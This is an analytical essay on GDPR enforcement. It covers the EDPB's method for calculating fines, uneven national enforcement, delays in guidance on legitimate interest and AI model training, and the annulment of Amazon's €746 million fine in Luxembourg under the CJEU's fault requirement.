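The EDPB responded to disputes over fines by writing down a method. When it published a first version in May 2022, its chair, Andrea Jelinek, said that from then on authorities would "follow the same methodology", as quoted in Otto Schmidt's *Calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2022). The final version, the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023), has five steps. The authority:

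1. identifies the processing and decides whether several breaches belong together;
2. sets a starting amount from the type of breach, its seriousness and the company's turnover;
3. raises or lowers this for aggravating or mitigating circumstances, such as earlier breaches or good cooperation;
4. checks that the result is below the legal maximum; and
5. adjusts it again if it is not effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

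Seriousness matters most in the second step. The authority considers, among other things, how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, how much harm it did, how sensitive the data were and whether the company acted deliberately. It then rates the breach as low, medium or high. The guidelines give a high rating to a telephone company that offers the numbers of its four million customers to telemarketers, against the advice of its own data protection officer. They give a low rating to an online shop that answers 5% of its customers' requests for their data up to three months late.

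Suppose that a retailer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion keeps every customer's full purchase history for ten years, and an authority finds a breach of storage limitation. Breaches of Article 5 fall under the 4% ceiling, so the maximum fine is €400 million. The rating leads to these starting amounts:

| Seriousness | Share of the legal maximum | Starting amount |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | €0–40 million |
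| Medium | 10–20% | €40–80 million |
| High | 20–100% | €80–400 million |

One authority might stress that nobody suffered provable harm, rate the breach as medium and start at €60 million. If it adds 10% because the retailer cooperated poorly, the fine is €66 million. Another might reason that ten years of purchases can reveal illnesses and pregnancies, rate the breach as high and start at €120 million. If it adds 25% for the same poor cooperation, the fine is €150 million. Both would have followed the guidelines, under which even two authorities that agree on a high rating could start at €80 million and €400 million.

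The Board acknowledges this and aims for harmonisation of the starting points and method for calculating fines "rather than harmonisation on the outcome". It doesn't require an authority to state the exact starting amount or how much each circumstance added. An outsider comparing two fines may therefore be unable to tell whether the authorities disagreed about the seriousness of the breach or about the company's behaviour afterwards.

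The WhatsApp fine was much lower than these figures would imply. Facebook's 2020 revenue was about $86 billion, or roughly €75 billion, so the 4% ceiling was about €3 billion. The DPC had described the breaches as very serious, and under the later guidelines a high rating would mean a starting amount of at least €600 million. The actual fine, even after the Board insisted on an increase, was about 7.5% of the ceiling, which is within the range for a breach of low seriousness. An authority could reduce the starting amount at the final step, but it would have to cut it by more than half to reach the actual fine.

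### Why national records differ

A country's total fines are a poor guide to how strictly its authority reads the principles. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) cites the DPC's annual report for 2023, which put Ireland's share of GDPR fines across the EU at 87%, presumably by value. Most were against Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. According to Arnal, the large amounts mostly resulted from the EDPB's decisions. Ireland therefore leads by value largely because companies chose to base themselves there and other authorities pushed its fines up. An authority without large technology companies in its territory might read every principle more strictly and still collect very little. Staff and budgets also matter, since a small authority may be able to handle many simple complaints but not an investigation as long as WhatsApp's.

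National law accounts for other differences. In Denmark, the courts impose the fines, not the data protection authority. Each member state decides whether its authority may fine public bodies, so the same failure at a public hospital may lead to a fine in one country and only an order in another. The guidelines also let authorities set fixed fines for some breaches, taking into account social and economic conditions in their own country.

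Legal traditions can influence an authority's arguments too. In the WhatsApp dispute, Germany's federal authority argued that a fine should reflect how sensitive a company is to punishment, which depends partly on its profits. The DPC replied that this was a principle of German law and did not belong in an EU decision. When Italy asked the DPC to give more weight to an earlier Dutch investigation of WhatsApp, it answered that doing so would make its decision harder to defend in the Irish courts. An authority that shares its colleagues' view of a principle may thus still take a cautious position because it expects to defend its decision before a particular court.

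Some of the remaining differences concern what the law means. Arnal summarises complaints that businesses and other organisations made to the European Commission for its second report on the GDPR. Authorities in three member states reportedly disagreed about the right legal basis for using personal data in a clinical trial, so a sponsor running one trial in all three might need a different legal basis in each. Authorities also disagreed about which organisations count as controllers, and some did not follow the EDPB's guidelines. These complaints come from organisations that the GDPR regulates, and Arnal uses them to argue that inconsistent enforcement holds back innovation. They show that such conflicts happen, but give little idea of how often.

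The clinical trial example concerns Article 6, whose six legal bases are more specific than anything in Article 5. Authorities can still disagree about a list of options if they have to interpret the words in each one. The dispute over Meta's contract was mainly about the meaning of "necessary", a word that also appears in the principles of minimisation and storage limitation.

### Is Ireland too lenient?

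Critics say the real problem is one authority, the DPC. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, describes the DPC's position on Meta's contract as lenient, and quotes another authority's warning that it "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument". If a company can replace a request for consent with a contract term, users have no real choice. Because the DPC supervises most of the large American technology companies, its reading would have applied to users throughout the EU if nobody had objected. Arnal notes that the DPC's decisions have often ended in the dispute procedure.

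The Facebook complainant's representatives also argued that the DPC had "failed to investigate the relevant facts". The campaign group noyb, led by Maximilian Schrems, published a copy of the decision with a warning on every page that the DPC had "reframed" many of noyb's arguments. The Board partly agreed. Because the DPC had not examined whether Meta processed sensitive data, the Board could not decide whether Meta needed consent to do so, and it told the DPC to carry out a new investigation.

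The Data Protection Commission (DPC) rejects much of this. In its account of the Meta cases, it stresses that it found serious breaches of transparency and proposed "very substantial fines", that the other authorities agreed with those findings, and that the Board rejected many of the objections. It defends its view of the contract as a description of what users actually sign up for. It refused to open the new investigation, arguing that the Board cannot order an independent authority to conduct an "open-ended and speculative" inquiry, and said it would ask the EU Court of Justice to annul the instruction.

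The DPC's case is stronger on interpretation than on fines. Only ten of 47 authorities objected to its reading of the contract, although others may have lacked the time to object. In the WhatsApp case, the Board backed the DPC on negligence and several other points. On the size of fines, most of the evidence is against the DPC. Every objection to the amount of the WhatsApp fine sought a higher one. In all three cases in the table, the Board told the DPC to raise the fine, and the DPC then chose a sum several times its own highest proposal. The DPC did want to fine the companies, but other authorities thought the companies would hardly notice the amounts it proposed.

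### New deadlines from 2027

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518, which will govern the procedure for cross-border cases from 2 April 2027. It sets common rules for when authorities must accept a complaint and when companies and complainants can present their views. An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Simpler cases can follow a procedure limited to 12 months. The DPC took just over 24 months from opening the WhatsApp inquiry to circulating its draft, which would exceed the normal limit but not the extended one.

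The regulation should reveal disagreements about the principles sooner, though it doesn't change what the principles mean. The lead authority will have to send the other authorities an early summary of the key issues, including the scope of the investigation, and they will be able to comment on it. Under that procedure, Hungary could have raised data minimisation while the DPC was still collecting evidence about WhatsApp.

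## How late does guidance arrive, and what happens in the meantime?

Companies have had to comply with the GDPR since 25 May 2018, but the EDPB took years to explain some of the regulation's duties. Companies have to guess what a duty requires until the first official explanation appears. The guidance lag is the wait for that explanation, counted from when the duty starts or a technology arrives.

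### How long the EDPB took

The EDPB normally publishes draft guidelines, consults the public and then adopts a final version. Companies often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis when they cannot obtain consent. The version history in the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which cover this basis, dates the draft to 8 October 2024 and the final text to 10 November 2026. Counting from May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, companies waited about 76 months for the draft and 101 for the final text.

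The table applies the same measure to six issues. For the two AI issues, the period starts on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Issue | Clock starts | Draft | Final text | Months to draft | Months to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to calculate a fine | May 2018 | May 2022 | May 2023 | 48 | 60 |
| Legitimate interest | May 2018 | October 2024 | November 2026 | 76 | 101 |
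| Anonymisation | May 2018 | July 2026 | None yet | 97 | – |
| When to impose a fine | May 2018 | September 2026 | None yet | 100 | – |
| AI models (Opinion 28/2024) | November 2022 | No draft stage | December 2024 | – | 24 |
| Web scraping for AI training | November 2022 | July 2026 | None yet | 43 | – |

For the first four issues these figures overstate the problem, because companies had older guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. The new text on when to fine replaces Working Party guidelines written for the GDPR itself, as the EDPB noted when it announced the draft, so on a strict definition there was no lag. The older opinions on legitimate interest and anonymisation date from 2014 and interpret the previous law. Matheson's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Legitimate Interests* describes the 2024 draft as an update of the legitimate interest opinion, and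 Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the July 2026 draft is meant to replace the anonymisation opinion. Companies had the least earlier guidance on AI models, the issue with the shortest gap in the table. The only earlier EU guidance was a May 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which offered only preliminary views.

The six issues are also unrepresentative of the EDPB's work. The Board endorsed Working Party guidelines on transparency and impact assessments on the day the GDPR began to apply, so the lag for those duties was zero.

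New technology explains only part of the delay. Legitimate interest is an old concept, and blockchain, a type of shared database whose entries are very hard to delete, is older than the GDPR. Yet the EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) were not final until July 2026. The Board has no legal deadline for guidelines. It took 25 months to finalise its draft on legitimate interest, but 12 months to finalise its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with the EU's law on online platforms. In its work programme for 2024–2025, the Board promised guidelines on anonymisation and on scraping for generative AI, but the drafts of both appeared only in July 2026. The anonymisation draft was ready by then partly because the Board had set up a "sprint team" that spring, as reported in Digital Watch's *EDPB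 adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

Waiting can also improve guidance. According to the Maltese IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), the anonymisation draft takes account of a September 2025 judgment of the EU Court of Justice. The Court held that the same data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people concerned. If the Board had adopted the guidelines a year earlier, it would probably have had to rewrite them.

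### Why Ireland asked for an opinion on AI models

A national authority that can't wait for guidelines can ask the Board for an opinion on a matter of general application. The Board has eight weeks to respond once the file is complete, or 14 in a complex case. Ireland's DPC made such a request on 4 September 2024. It had recently persuaded Meta to pause its AI training, and the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) traces the request to that pause. The DPC told the Board that the national authorities had no harmonised position on AI models. The Board issued its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December, about 15 weeks after the request. Most of the two years between ChatGPT's release and the opinion had therefore passed before any authority requested one.

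The DPC wanted to know whether a trained model itself contains personal data. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so if the model is anonymous, nobody can demand that a developer erase their data from it. A language model stores numerical parameters adjusted during training, not a copy of each text. In July 2024 the authority of the German state of Hamburg had argued that these numbers do not meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people, as G'sell recounts. The EDPB instead held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and pointed to research showing that people can sometimes extract it.

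Under the Opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through a query, intentionally or not, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They should therefore expect more testing of a model open to the public than of one that only a company's employees can use.

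The EDPB lists evidence that a developer might offer, such as how it chose and filtered its sources and how the model withstood known attacks. One such attack is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The Board calls the list "non-prescriptive and non-exhaustive" and gives no figure for "insignificant". The standard may be hard to meet. PPC Land (2026) cites research from the University of Tübingen that put the share of training data that large language models memorise word for word at between 0.1% and 10%. The Board does say that if an authority cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the measures were effective, it may find a breach of accountability. The Greek authority made a similar finding against PwC.

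### Legitimate interest and unlawfully trained models

The DPC also asked how a developer can justify training on the basis of legitimate interest. The EDPB applied its usual three-step test. Suppose that a company wants to scrape public forums to train a chatbot:

1. The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. The personal data must be necessary. If the company could achieve the same purpose just as effectively without them, or with fewer, it fails this step.
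3. People's interests and rights must not override the company's. The authority looks at the kind of data, the possible harm and whether forum users could reasonably expect this use. A sentence in the company's privacy policy is not enough to create that expectation.

A company that would otherwise fail the third step can add safeguards. It can leave out websites that object to scraping, replace names with invented ones, or wait between collecting the data and training so that people have time to object. Safeguards that the GDPR already requires do not count. But data minimisation may require a company to filter out some names, so the company has to decide how much filtering the principle requires before it can count any further filtering as a safeguard.

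The last question was what happens to a model that a developer trained unlawfully. An authority may fine the developer, or order it to delete some or all of the training data or even the model. For the later use of the model, the Board distinguished three situations:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes that use unlawful too.
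- If another company uses such a model, the authority asks whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained it, for example whether a regulator or court had already found a breach.
- If the developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect it.

A developer can keep using an unlawfully trained model if it proves that the model is anonymous, although it may still be fined for the training. A great deal of money therefore depends on the meaning of "insignificant", which is undefined.

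The Opinion establishes that developers cannot assume every trained model is anonymous, and that they may in principle rely on legitimate interest. On almost everything else, the Board tells authorities to decide case by case. It also left out several subjects, including impact assessments and sensitive data such as health information. The second omission is serious because scraped text almost inevitably contains some sensitive data, and the Board cited a judgment holding that a mixed dataset with even one sensitive item needs a special exemption.

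Readers drew opposite conclusions from the Opinion. The law firm WSGR's *EU Privacy Regulators Confirm That Legitimate Interest Is a Valid Legal Basis* (2024) presented it as approval of that basis. *The EDPB's Rorschach Test*, by the digital rights network EDRi, said that everyone seemed to see in it what they wanted to see.

### Nineteen guidelines on one legal basis

National authorities began writing guidance before the EDPB did. Spain's authority published an introduction to AI and the GDPR in February 2020, Germany's authorities issued a joint paper in May 2024, and France's CNIL followed a month later. *How the Legal Basis for AI Training is Framed* (2026), by Wenlong Li and three co-authors, compares 19 such documents issued in Europe, Asia, Australia and the Americas between 2020 and 2024.

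All 19 documents recognise legitimate interest as a relevant basis for training, according to PPC Land. The authorities agree less about what a developer must do. Only the CNIL and the authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg name specific purposes they consider sufficient, such as detecting fraud. Others accept broad aims such as improving a product. Britain's authority first played down the need to justify scraping, arguing that developers had no practical alternative, but later insisted on a justification.

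Li and the co-authors found that the authorities agreed most on giving people a way to opt out, only partly on what people can reasonably expect, and least on data minimisation and whether scraping is necessary. In most of the documents, authorities tell developers to use only strictly necessary data but provide no benchmarks, and they rarely punish excessive collection. Li and the co-authors warn that legitimate interest could become "little more than a formality".

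Some of this variety reflects different laws, since several of the authorities do not apply the GDPR. The study covers guidance only up to 2024, so it cannot show whether Opinion 28/2024 has since brought European authorities into closer agreement. But it suggests that a company operating in several countries could read all the available guidance and still not know how much data it may collect.

In a consultation submission, Li, Li and Zhang asked the EDPB for criteria covering the different stages and tests of legitimate interest, particularly for AI. The final guidelines of November 2026 have separate sections on fraud prevention, direct marketing and network security, but none on AI. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover part of the subject but are still in draft. They recommend that developers set precise collection criteria in advance,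 exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, and record when they collected each item. They also suggest that collecting small amounts of sensitive data by accident may be lawful if the developer took serious steps to prevent it.

Some of the draft's examples come close to specific rules. Developers must normally notify people whose data they hold, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that the exemption would probably cover a developer that collected data without direct identifiers on millions of people over 20 years, but not one that targeted 5,000 identifiable people over two years. By the time the Board published these examples, developers had trained several generations of models on scraped text.

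### What firms and regulators did while they waited

Developers generally went ahead without waiting for guidance and changed course when a regulator objected. OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The DPC negotiated with Meta and took X to court over the training of the chatbot Grok. Such interventions can change a product quickly, but other developers learn little about what the law requires of them from a private negotiation. The Forum says there is a lot of guidance on AI training but there are almost no final decisions.

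Outside AI, authorities imposed fines without waiting for guidance. The DPC fined WhatsApp eight months before the EDPB published its first draft guidance on calculating fines. In December 2023, the CNIL rejected Amazon France Logistique's claim of legitimate interest and fined the company, ten months before the EDPB published its draft on legitimate interest. The Conseil d'État later overturned part of the CNIL's decision, so the CNIL too might have benefited from earlier guidance.

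### Does the lag make principles obsolete?

G'sell argues that authorities struggle to find a workable interpretation of broad principles and meanwhile act differently in each country. In Norway, one complaint about accuracy concerned a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. A developer cannot reliably prevent such false claims or systematically correct them afterwards. Erasure is no easier, since reliably removing one person's data from a trained model may require training a new one.

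One argument for principles is that they apply to a new technology from its first day, whereas a specific rule would have been written for an older one. A legislator in 2016 might have required companies to delete a person's database entry within 30 days of a request. That rule would be easy to enforce for a shop's customer list, but it would not work for a language model, which has no such entry. Because the GDPR's duties were general, Italy could act against ChatGPT about four months after its release, without any guidance on generative AI.

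The history of anonymisation supports the reply. In its 2014 opinion, the Working Party tested anonymisation by asking whether anyone could single out a person in a dataset, link that person's records or infer information about them. A decade later, the EDPB observed that AI models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate or link, and said that such models would very likely need a more thorough evaluation. It still made sense to ask whether somebody could be identified, but the detailed test for answering that question had become dated.

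New legislation has been no faster. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the European Commission proposed to state in the GDPR that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI training. PPC Land reported that the proposal was still contested in March 2026 and that four governments had formally opposed changing the GDPR.

But the reply holds only if an authority can enforce a principle before anyone has explained it. An authority can fine a company only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently, and a company that acted before the guidance arrived can argue that it could not have known what the principle required.

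## What do courts do with fines for breach of a principle?

The biggest test so far of the fault requirement, that a breach be intentional or negligent, is Amazon's dispute with Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD. In 2021 the CNPD fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest fine under the GDPR. In March 2026 a court annulled the fine, although it agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

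### The Amazon case in Luxembourg

Amazon used data about its customers' behaviour to choose which advertisements to show them. It did not ask for their consent and relied on its legitimate interest as the legal basis. The dates up to 2021 come from the Tribunal administratif's *Ordonnance* (2021), an interim order by the court of first instance. The later dates come from CNPD (2025) and PPC Land (2026).

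- 28 May 2018: La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, complained to the CNIL three days after the GDPR began to apply. The CNPD took the case as lead authority.
- 5 April 2019: The CNPD opened an investigation into Amazon's legal basis and its use of cookies.
- 25 June 2020: The investigator sent Amazon the formal charges.
- 15 July 2021: The CNPD issued a 127-page decision with the fine. It also ordered Amazon to comply within six months, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay.
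- 15 October 2021: Amazon appealed to the Administrative Tribunal.
- 17 December 2021: The Tribunal's president suspended the orders to comply. The fine was not payable until all appeals had ended.
- 18 March 2025: The Tribunal rejected Amazon's appeal and upheld the whole decision.
- 25 April 2025: Amazon appealed to the Administrative Court, the higher court.
- 8 January 2026: Both sides told the Court that Amazon now complied with the law.
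- 12 March 2026: The Court annulled the CNPD's decision and sent the case back to it.

The CNPD's president, Tine Larsen, confirmed in an interview in August 2026 that it is working on a new decision with the other EU authorities (RTL Lëtzebuerg, *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof*, 2026). The CNPD has to establish whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, and whether a fine and other measures would be proportionate. Amazon currently has no fine to pay, more than eight years after the complaint, and Larsen said it was too early to predict the date or result of the new decision.

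The CNPD's decision to fine Amazon lists breaches of Articles 6, 12 to 17 and 21, but not Article 5. The CMS database nevertheless files the case under breaches of general principles, lists the articles as "unknown" and now shows the amount as zero (Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 778*). So the largest fine usually counted as a fine for breaching principles was formally for breaching more specific articles. The main dispute was still about an open-ended duty, the test for legitimate interest.

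### Why the court annulled the fine

The Administrative Court upheld most of the breaches. It agreed that legitimate interest could not justify the advertising as Amazon ran it in 2019, that the privacy notices were inadequate, and that Amazon had not properly respected customers' rights to see, correct and erase their data. The CNPD (2026) said the Court had endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety".

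On legitimate interest, the Court relied partly on what Amazon did later. Amazon had argued that consent was no real alternative because it would limit targeting to customers who agreed. By January 2026 it had switched to consent, and it did not claim that its advertising had become less effective. The Court took this as evidence that the earlier processing had not been necessary. That is reasonable for deciding whether there was a breach, since Amazon had the chance to show that consent worked less well. But a change made by 2026 is weak evidence of what the company should have known in 2019, which is what matters for the fine.

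The fine fell because the CNPD had left out two steps, either of which would have been enough to annul the decision according to PPC Land:

- Fault. Article 83 tells authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent. The CNPD treated this only as a factor in setting the amount. It accepted that Amazon had not acted intentionally and had assessed its own compliance in good faith, and counted this in the company's favour. It never asked whether Amazon had been negligent, as it conceded at the hearing.
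- Milder measures. The CNPD could have chosen a reprimand or an order without a fine. The Court found that it had instead imposed a fine almost automatically, and the CNPD had repeatedly described fines in its submissions as "the rule". It had not considered whether something less would do, given that Amazon had offered to cooperate and had already changed some of its practices.

The Court also removed the charge under Article 21, which concerns the right to object to processing. The investigator had discussed Amazon's opt-out only when considering legitimate interest. The CNPD first called the opt-out a separate breach in its final decision, when Amazon could no longer respond. The CNPD may bring the charge again if it follows the proper procedure.

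The judges declined to assess negligence themselves, because Amazon was entitled to a first assessment that it could then challenge. The lower court had upheld the fine a year earlier, so judges in the same country disagreed about whether the CNPD's omissions were serious enough to justify annulling it.

### The fault requirement

The Administrative Court was following two judgments that the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) gave on 5 December 2023. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), Berlin's data protection authority inspected a German property company's archive in 2017, found that the company could not show whether it still needed the tenant data stored there, and told it to delete what it did not need. After a second inspection in 2019, the authority fined the company about €14.4 million, relying on storage limitation among other principles. *Nacionalinis* (C-683/21) concerned a €12,000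 fine on a Lithuanian public health centre that had commissioned a COVID-19 app from a private developer.

The CJEU held in both cases that any fine under Article 83 requires an intentional or negligent breach. *RGPD : l'amende est réservée aux violations fautives du règlement* (Wery, 2023) notes that the authority therefore has to prove fault before it can fine. According to PPC Land, the CJEU reasoned that the EU legislature had not thought fines without fault were needed to protect people's data well.

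A controller is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", so a company can be negligent even if it didn't know that it was infringing the GDPR. An authority also doesn't need to prove that the company's managers knew about the conduct, which would be difficult in a large organisation.

The CNPD issued its decision more than two years before these judgments, but they still counted against it. When the CJEU interprets a law, its reading normally applies from the day the law took effect, so the CNPD had to meet a condition in 2021 that the CJEU spelled out only in 2023. The same doctrine applies to companies when a court explains a principle years after they acted. Unlike the CNPD, which had no comparable excuse, a company can at least argue that it was not negligent.

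### Can a firm be negligent about a principle nobody has explained?

Amazon says publicly that it could not have known what the law required. A spokesperson told Paperjam (2026) that "an ambiguous new privacy law" had come into force in 2018 "with no clear guidance" on how it applied to relevant advertising, and that the company had worked in good faith to give customers control.

The CJEU's test, read literally, gives this argument some force. If a principle has several reasonable interpretations and a company chooses one that a court later rejects, the company may well have been unaware that it was acting unlawfully. Black called this interpretative risk. On the literal reading, a company could not be fined until a regulator or court had made the principle's meaning fairly clear.

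But the CJEU took its wording from competition law, where it has been strict about such arguments. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), Austrian freight companies had agreed on tariffs. A law firm had advised them that the arrangement was lawful, and an Austrian court had accepted it under national law. The CJEU held that neither fact protected them from a fine. If a mistake based on a lawyer's advice is no defence, a lack of guidance is unlikely to be one by itself. However, price-fixing between competitors is a well-known offence, and a company that has to weigh its own interests against its customers' has much less basis for judging what is lawful.

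Whether the CNPD can show negligence probably depends on the breach. Under Article 13, a privacy notice must state the legal basis for the processing. The CNPD examined Amazon's notice from October 2018 and observed that a later version, from December 2020, expressly named legitimate interest. If the earlier notice did not, the CNPD should find negligence easy to show, because the article states the requirement explicitly. Negligence will be harder to show for Amazon's choice of legitimate interest as its legal basis. The Article 29 Working Party had warned in 2014 that this basis did not allow companies to monitor customers unduly and build detailed profiles of them without their knowledge or a workable way to object. The CNPD can argue that this warning put Amazon on notice, but Amazon can answer that it offered an opt-out.

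PPC Land reports that the CNPD must now assess negligence for each confirmed breach, based on the law and practice of the period from April 2019. The fault requirement therefore protects companies more when a duty is vague than when it is specific, and a regulator may prove a breach of an open-ended duty but still be unable to impose a fine.

It can sometimes prove both. When the Conseil d'État cut Amazon France Logistique's fine, it still treated the company's excessive storage of data as serious negligence, even though minimisation is an open-ended duty. Authorities can also remove most of the doubt by warning a company first. After the 2017 inspection, Deutsche Wohnen could hardly claim not to know the authority's view of its archive. But the company may then escape a fine for what it did before the warning, which gives it less reason to work out the duty for itself.

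### Must the law be clear before anyone can be punished?

In its appeal, Amazon also argued more broadly that the CNPD should have clarified the law before imposing a fine, either by issuing guidance on interest-based advertising or by using a procedure that would clarify the alleged breaches and possible remedies.

The objection rests on legal certainty, the requirement that people can know the law before they act. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbid punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time, and courts have read them as requiring the law to be reasonably foreseeable. A fine for unfairness seems vulnerable to this objection. TikTok, for example, learned that its two pop-ups were unfair when it received the decision fining it.

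Even so, European courts have generally accepted broad wording. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacists were allowed to sell, including vitamin C and antiseptic, argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. French lower courts had disagreed about such products. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint, reasoning that many laws have to use general terms and that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it. The Court expects professionals in particular to assess the risks of their work carefully.

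The CJEU reasoned similarly in *AC-Treuhand* (C-194/14 P, 2015). A Swiss consultancy had organised meetings and provided other services for companies in a cartel, though it didn't trade in the products itself. It argued that nobody could have foreseen that the ban on anti-competitive agreements covered a consultant. The EU courts had not yet ruled on that specific point when the conduct took place, but the CJEU held that this was no defence, because the firm should have expected the result, if necessary after taking advice.

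These judgments make it unlikely that a court would strike down the GDPR's principles as too vague to support a fine, but individual fines could still be overturned. The CJEU has also held in competition cases that a court may not apply a new interpretation of an offence to past conduct if nobody could reasonably have foreseen that interpretation. The consultancy in *AC-Treuhand* had decades of case law on what counted as an agreement, while a company deciding in 2018 whether a button's colour was "fair" had almost nothing comparable. Fines for the earliest breaches of the least explained principles are therefore the most likely to be overturned on this ground.

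### Orders need more precision than fines

Judges may be less tolerant of vagueness in an order that tells a company what to do next. The CNPD had ordered Amazon to find a valid legal basis for its advertising, without saying which one. The CNPD argued that Amazon could comply in several ways and that the accountability principle required the company to choose one. It said that it was not a "help-desk" and that its job was to check the result afterwards.

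In December 2021 the Tribunal's president, Marc Sünnen, suspended the orders because Amazon would have had to choose its measures with little way of knowing whether the CNPD would accept them. If the CNPD later rejected them, Amazon could owe €746,000 a day from 15 January 2022. By the time the Tribunal ruled in March 2025, the total would have reached about €864 million, more than the fine. Amazon had also told the president that the changes would take tens of thousands of hours of engineering work and that it could not easily reverse them.

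Sünnen distinguished between an order to stop a particular practice, which needs little explanation, and an order to take action, which must be precise enough for the company to follow. The GDPR partly supports this. Article 58 allows an authority to order compliance "in a specified manner" where appropriate, and the recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) call for measures to be clear and unambiguous. The CNPD had also acknowledged that Amazon changed its practices during the investigation, without saying whether the changes were sufficient.

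The president suggested that the CNPD could have first required Amazon to propose measures by a set date, then approved or corrected them and made them binding under a daily penalty. Under this procedure, the company applies its knowledge of its own systems, and the regulator turns the open-ended duty into specific rules before it threatens a penalty.

This was only an interim finding, based on a brief examination of the arguments. The Tribunal upheld the orders when it decided the case in 2025. The Administrative Court never had to decide whether they were too vague, because Amazon had complied by then. Still, the interim order relieved Amazon for more than three years of the duty to follow the CNPD's instructions.

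### Choosing and calculating a penalty

The Luxembourg judges based the requirement to consider milder measures on *Land Hessen* (C-768/21), a CJEU judgment of September 2024. An employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her and reported the incident to the data protection authority, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The authority took no further action, but the customer thought it had to fine the bank.

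The CJEU held that an authority that finds a breach must respond appropriately, but need not impose a fine or use any other corrective power if this is not necessary to remedy the problem and ensure that the company obeys the law. *L'autorité de contrôle est-elle obligée de sanctionner une violation du RGPD ?* (Wery, 2024) accordingly stresses that a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. In the German case, this discretion allowed the authority to take no further action. In Luxembourg, it counted against the regulator, because an authority with a choice of measures must show that it considered which to use.

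That requirement could weaken deterrence if a company can avoid a fine by changing its conduct once an investigation begins. Amazon earned money from its advertising throughout the dispute, and its later switch to consent did not take away those profits. However, the Administrative Court did not rule out a fine for past conduct, and authorities keep wide discretion. The CNPD could still conclude that a fine is necessary if it explains why an order or a reprimand would not be enough.

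Large companies did worse on the question of whose turnover counts when a fine is set. *ILVA* (C-383/23), decided in February 2025, concerned a Danish furniture chain accused of keeping the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, about €200,000, based on the turnover of ILVA's whole corporate group. The first court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed a fine of 100,000 kroner.

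The CJEU held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the "undertaking", a term from competition law for the whole economic unit, which can include a parent company and its other subsidiaries. If a subsidiary with a turnover of €300 million is part of an undertaking with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum fine for breaching a principle is €200 million, rather than the €20 million that would apply on the subsidiary's turnover alone. The authority must also consider the undertaking's economic strength when it checks that the actual fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The ruling supports the EDPB's position on turnover in the WhatsApp dispute.

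### Losing on procedure and losing on substance

The two Amazon cases show that a regulator can lose because a court rejects its view of the law or because of how it reached its decision. When the Conseil d'État held that some of Amazon France Logistique's real-time monitoring was lawful, it changed what the law allowed. Other employers in France could rely on the ruling, and the CNIL could not restore its own view by writing a better decision. In Luxembourg, the court confirmed the CNPD's view of the law but annulled the penalty because of how the authority had reached it. Other companies cannot rely on that judgment to argue that Amazon's earlier advertising was lawful, and the CNPD can try again to impose a penalty.

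A regulator's procedural mistake can spare a company a fine, just as a victory on the substance would. The CNPD has to examine what Amazon could have known seven years earlier, having accepted in 2021 that the company acted in good faith. If it finds no negligence, it will be unable to fine Amazon for breaches that two courts have confirmed.

Other authorities that imposed fines before December 2023 may face the same argument if appeals are still open. Its strength depends largely on what their decisions said about fault. WhatsApp, for example, cannot simply claim that the DPC and the EDPB failed to consider fault, because both had found the company negligent.

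### WhatsApp's challenge to the EDPB

WhatsApp raised a different question, whether a company can challenge an EDPB decision directly. According to eucrim's *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*, the company contested the DPC's €225 million fine in the Irish courts and also asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's decision. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case because it regarded the EDPB's decision as an intermediate step. It told WhatsApp to challenge only the final decision before a national court.

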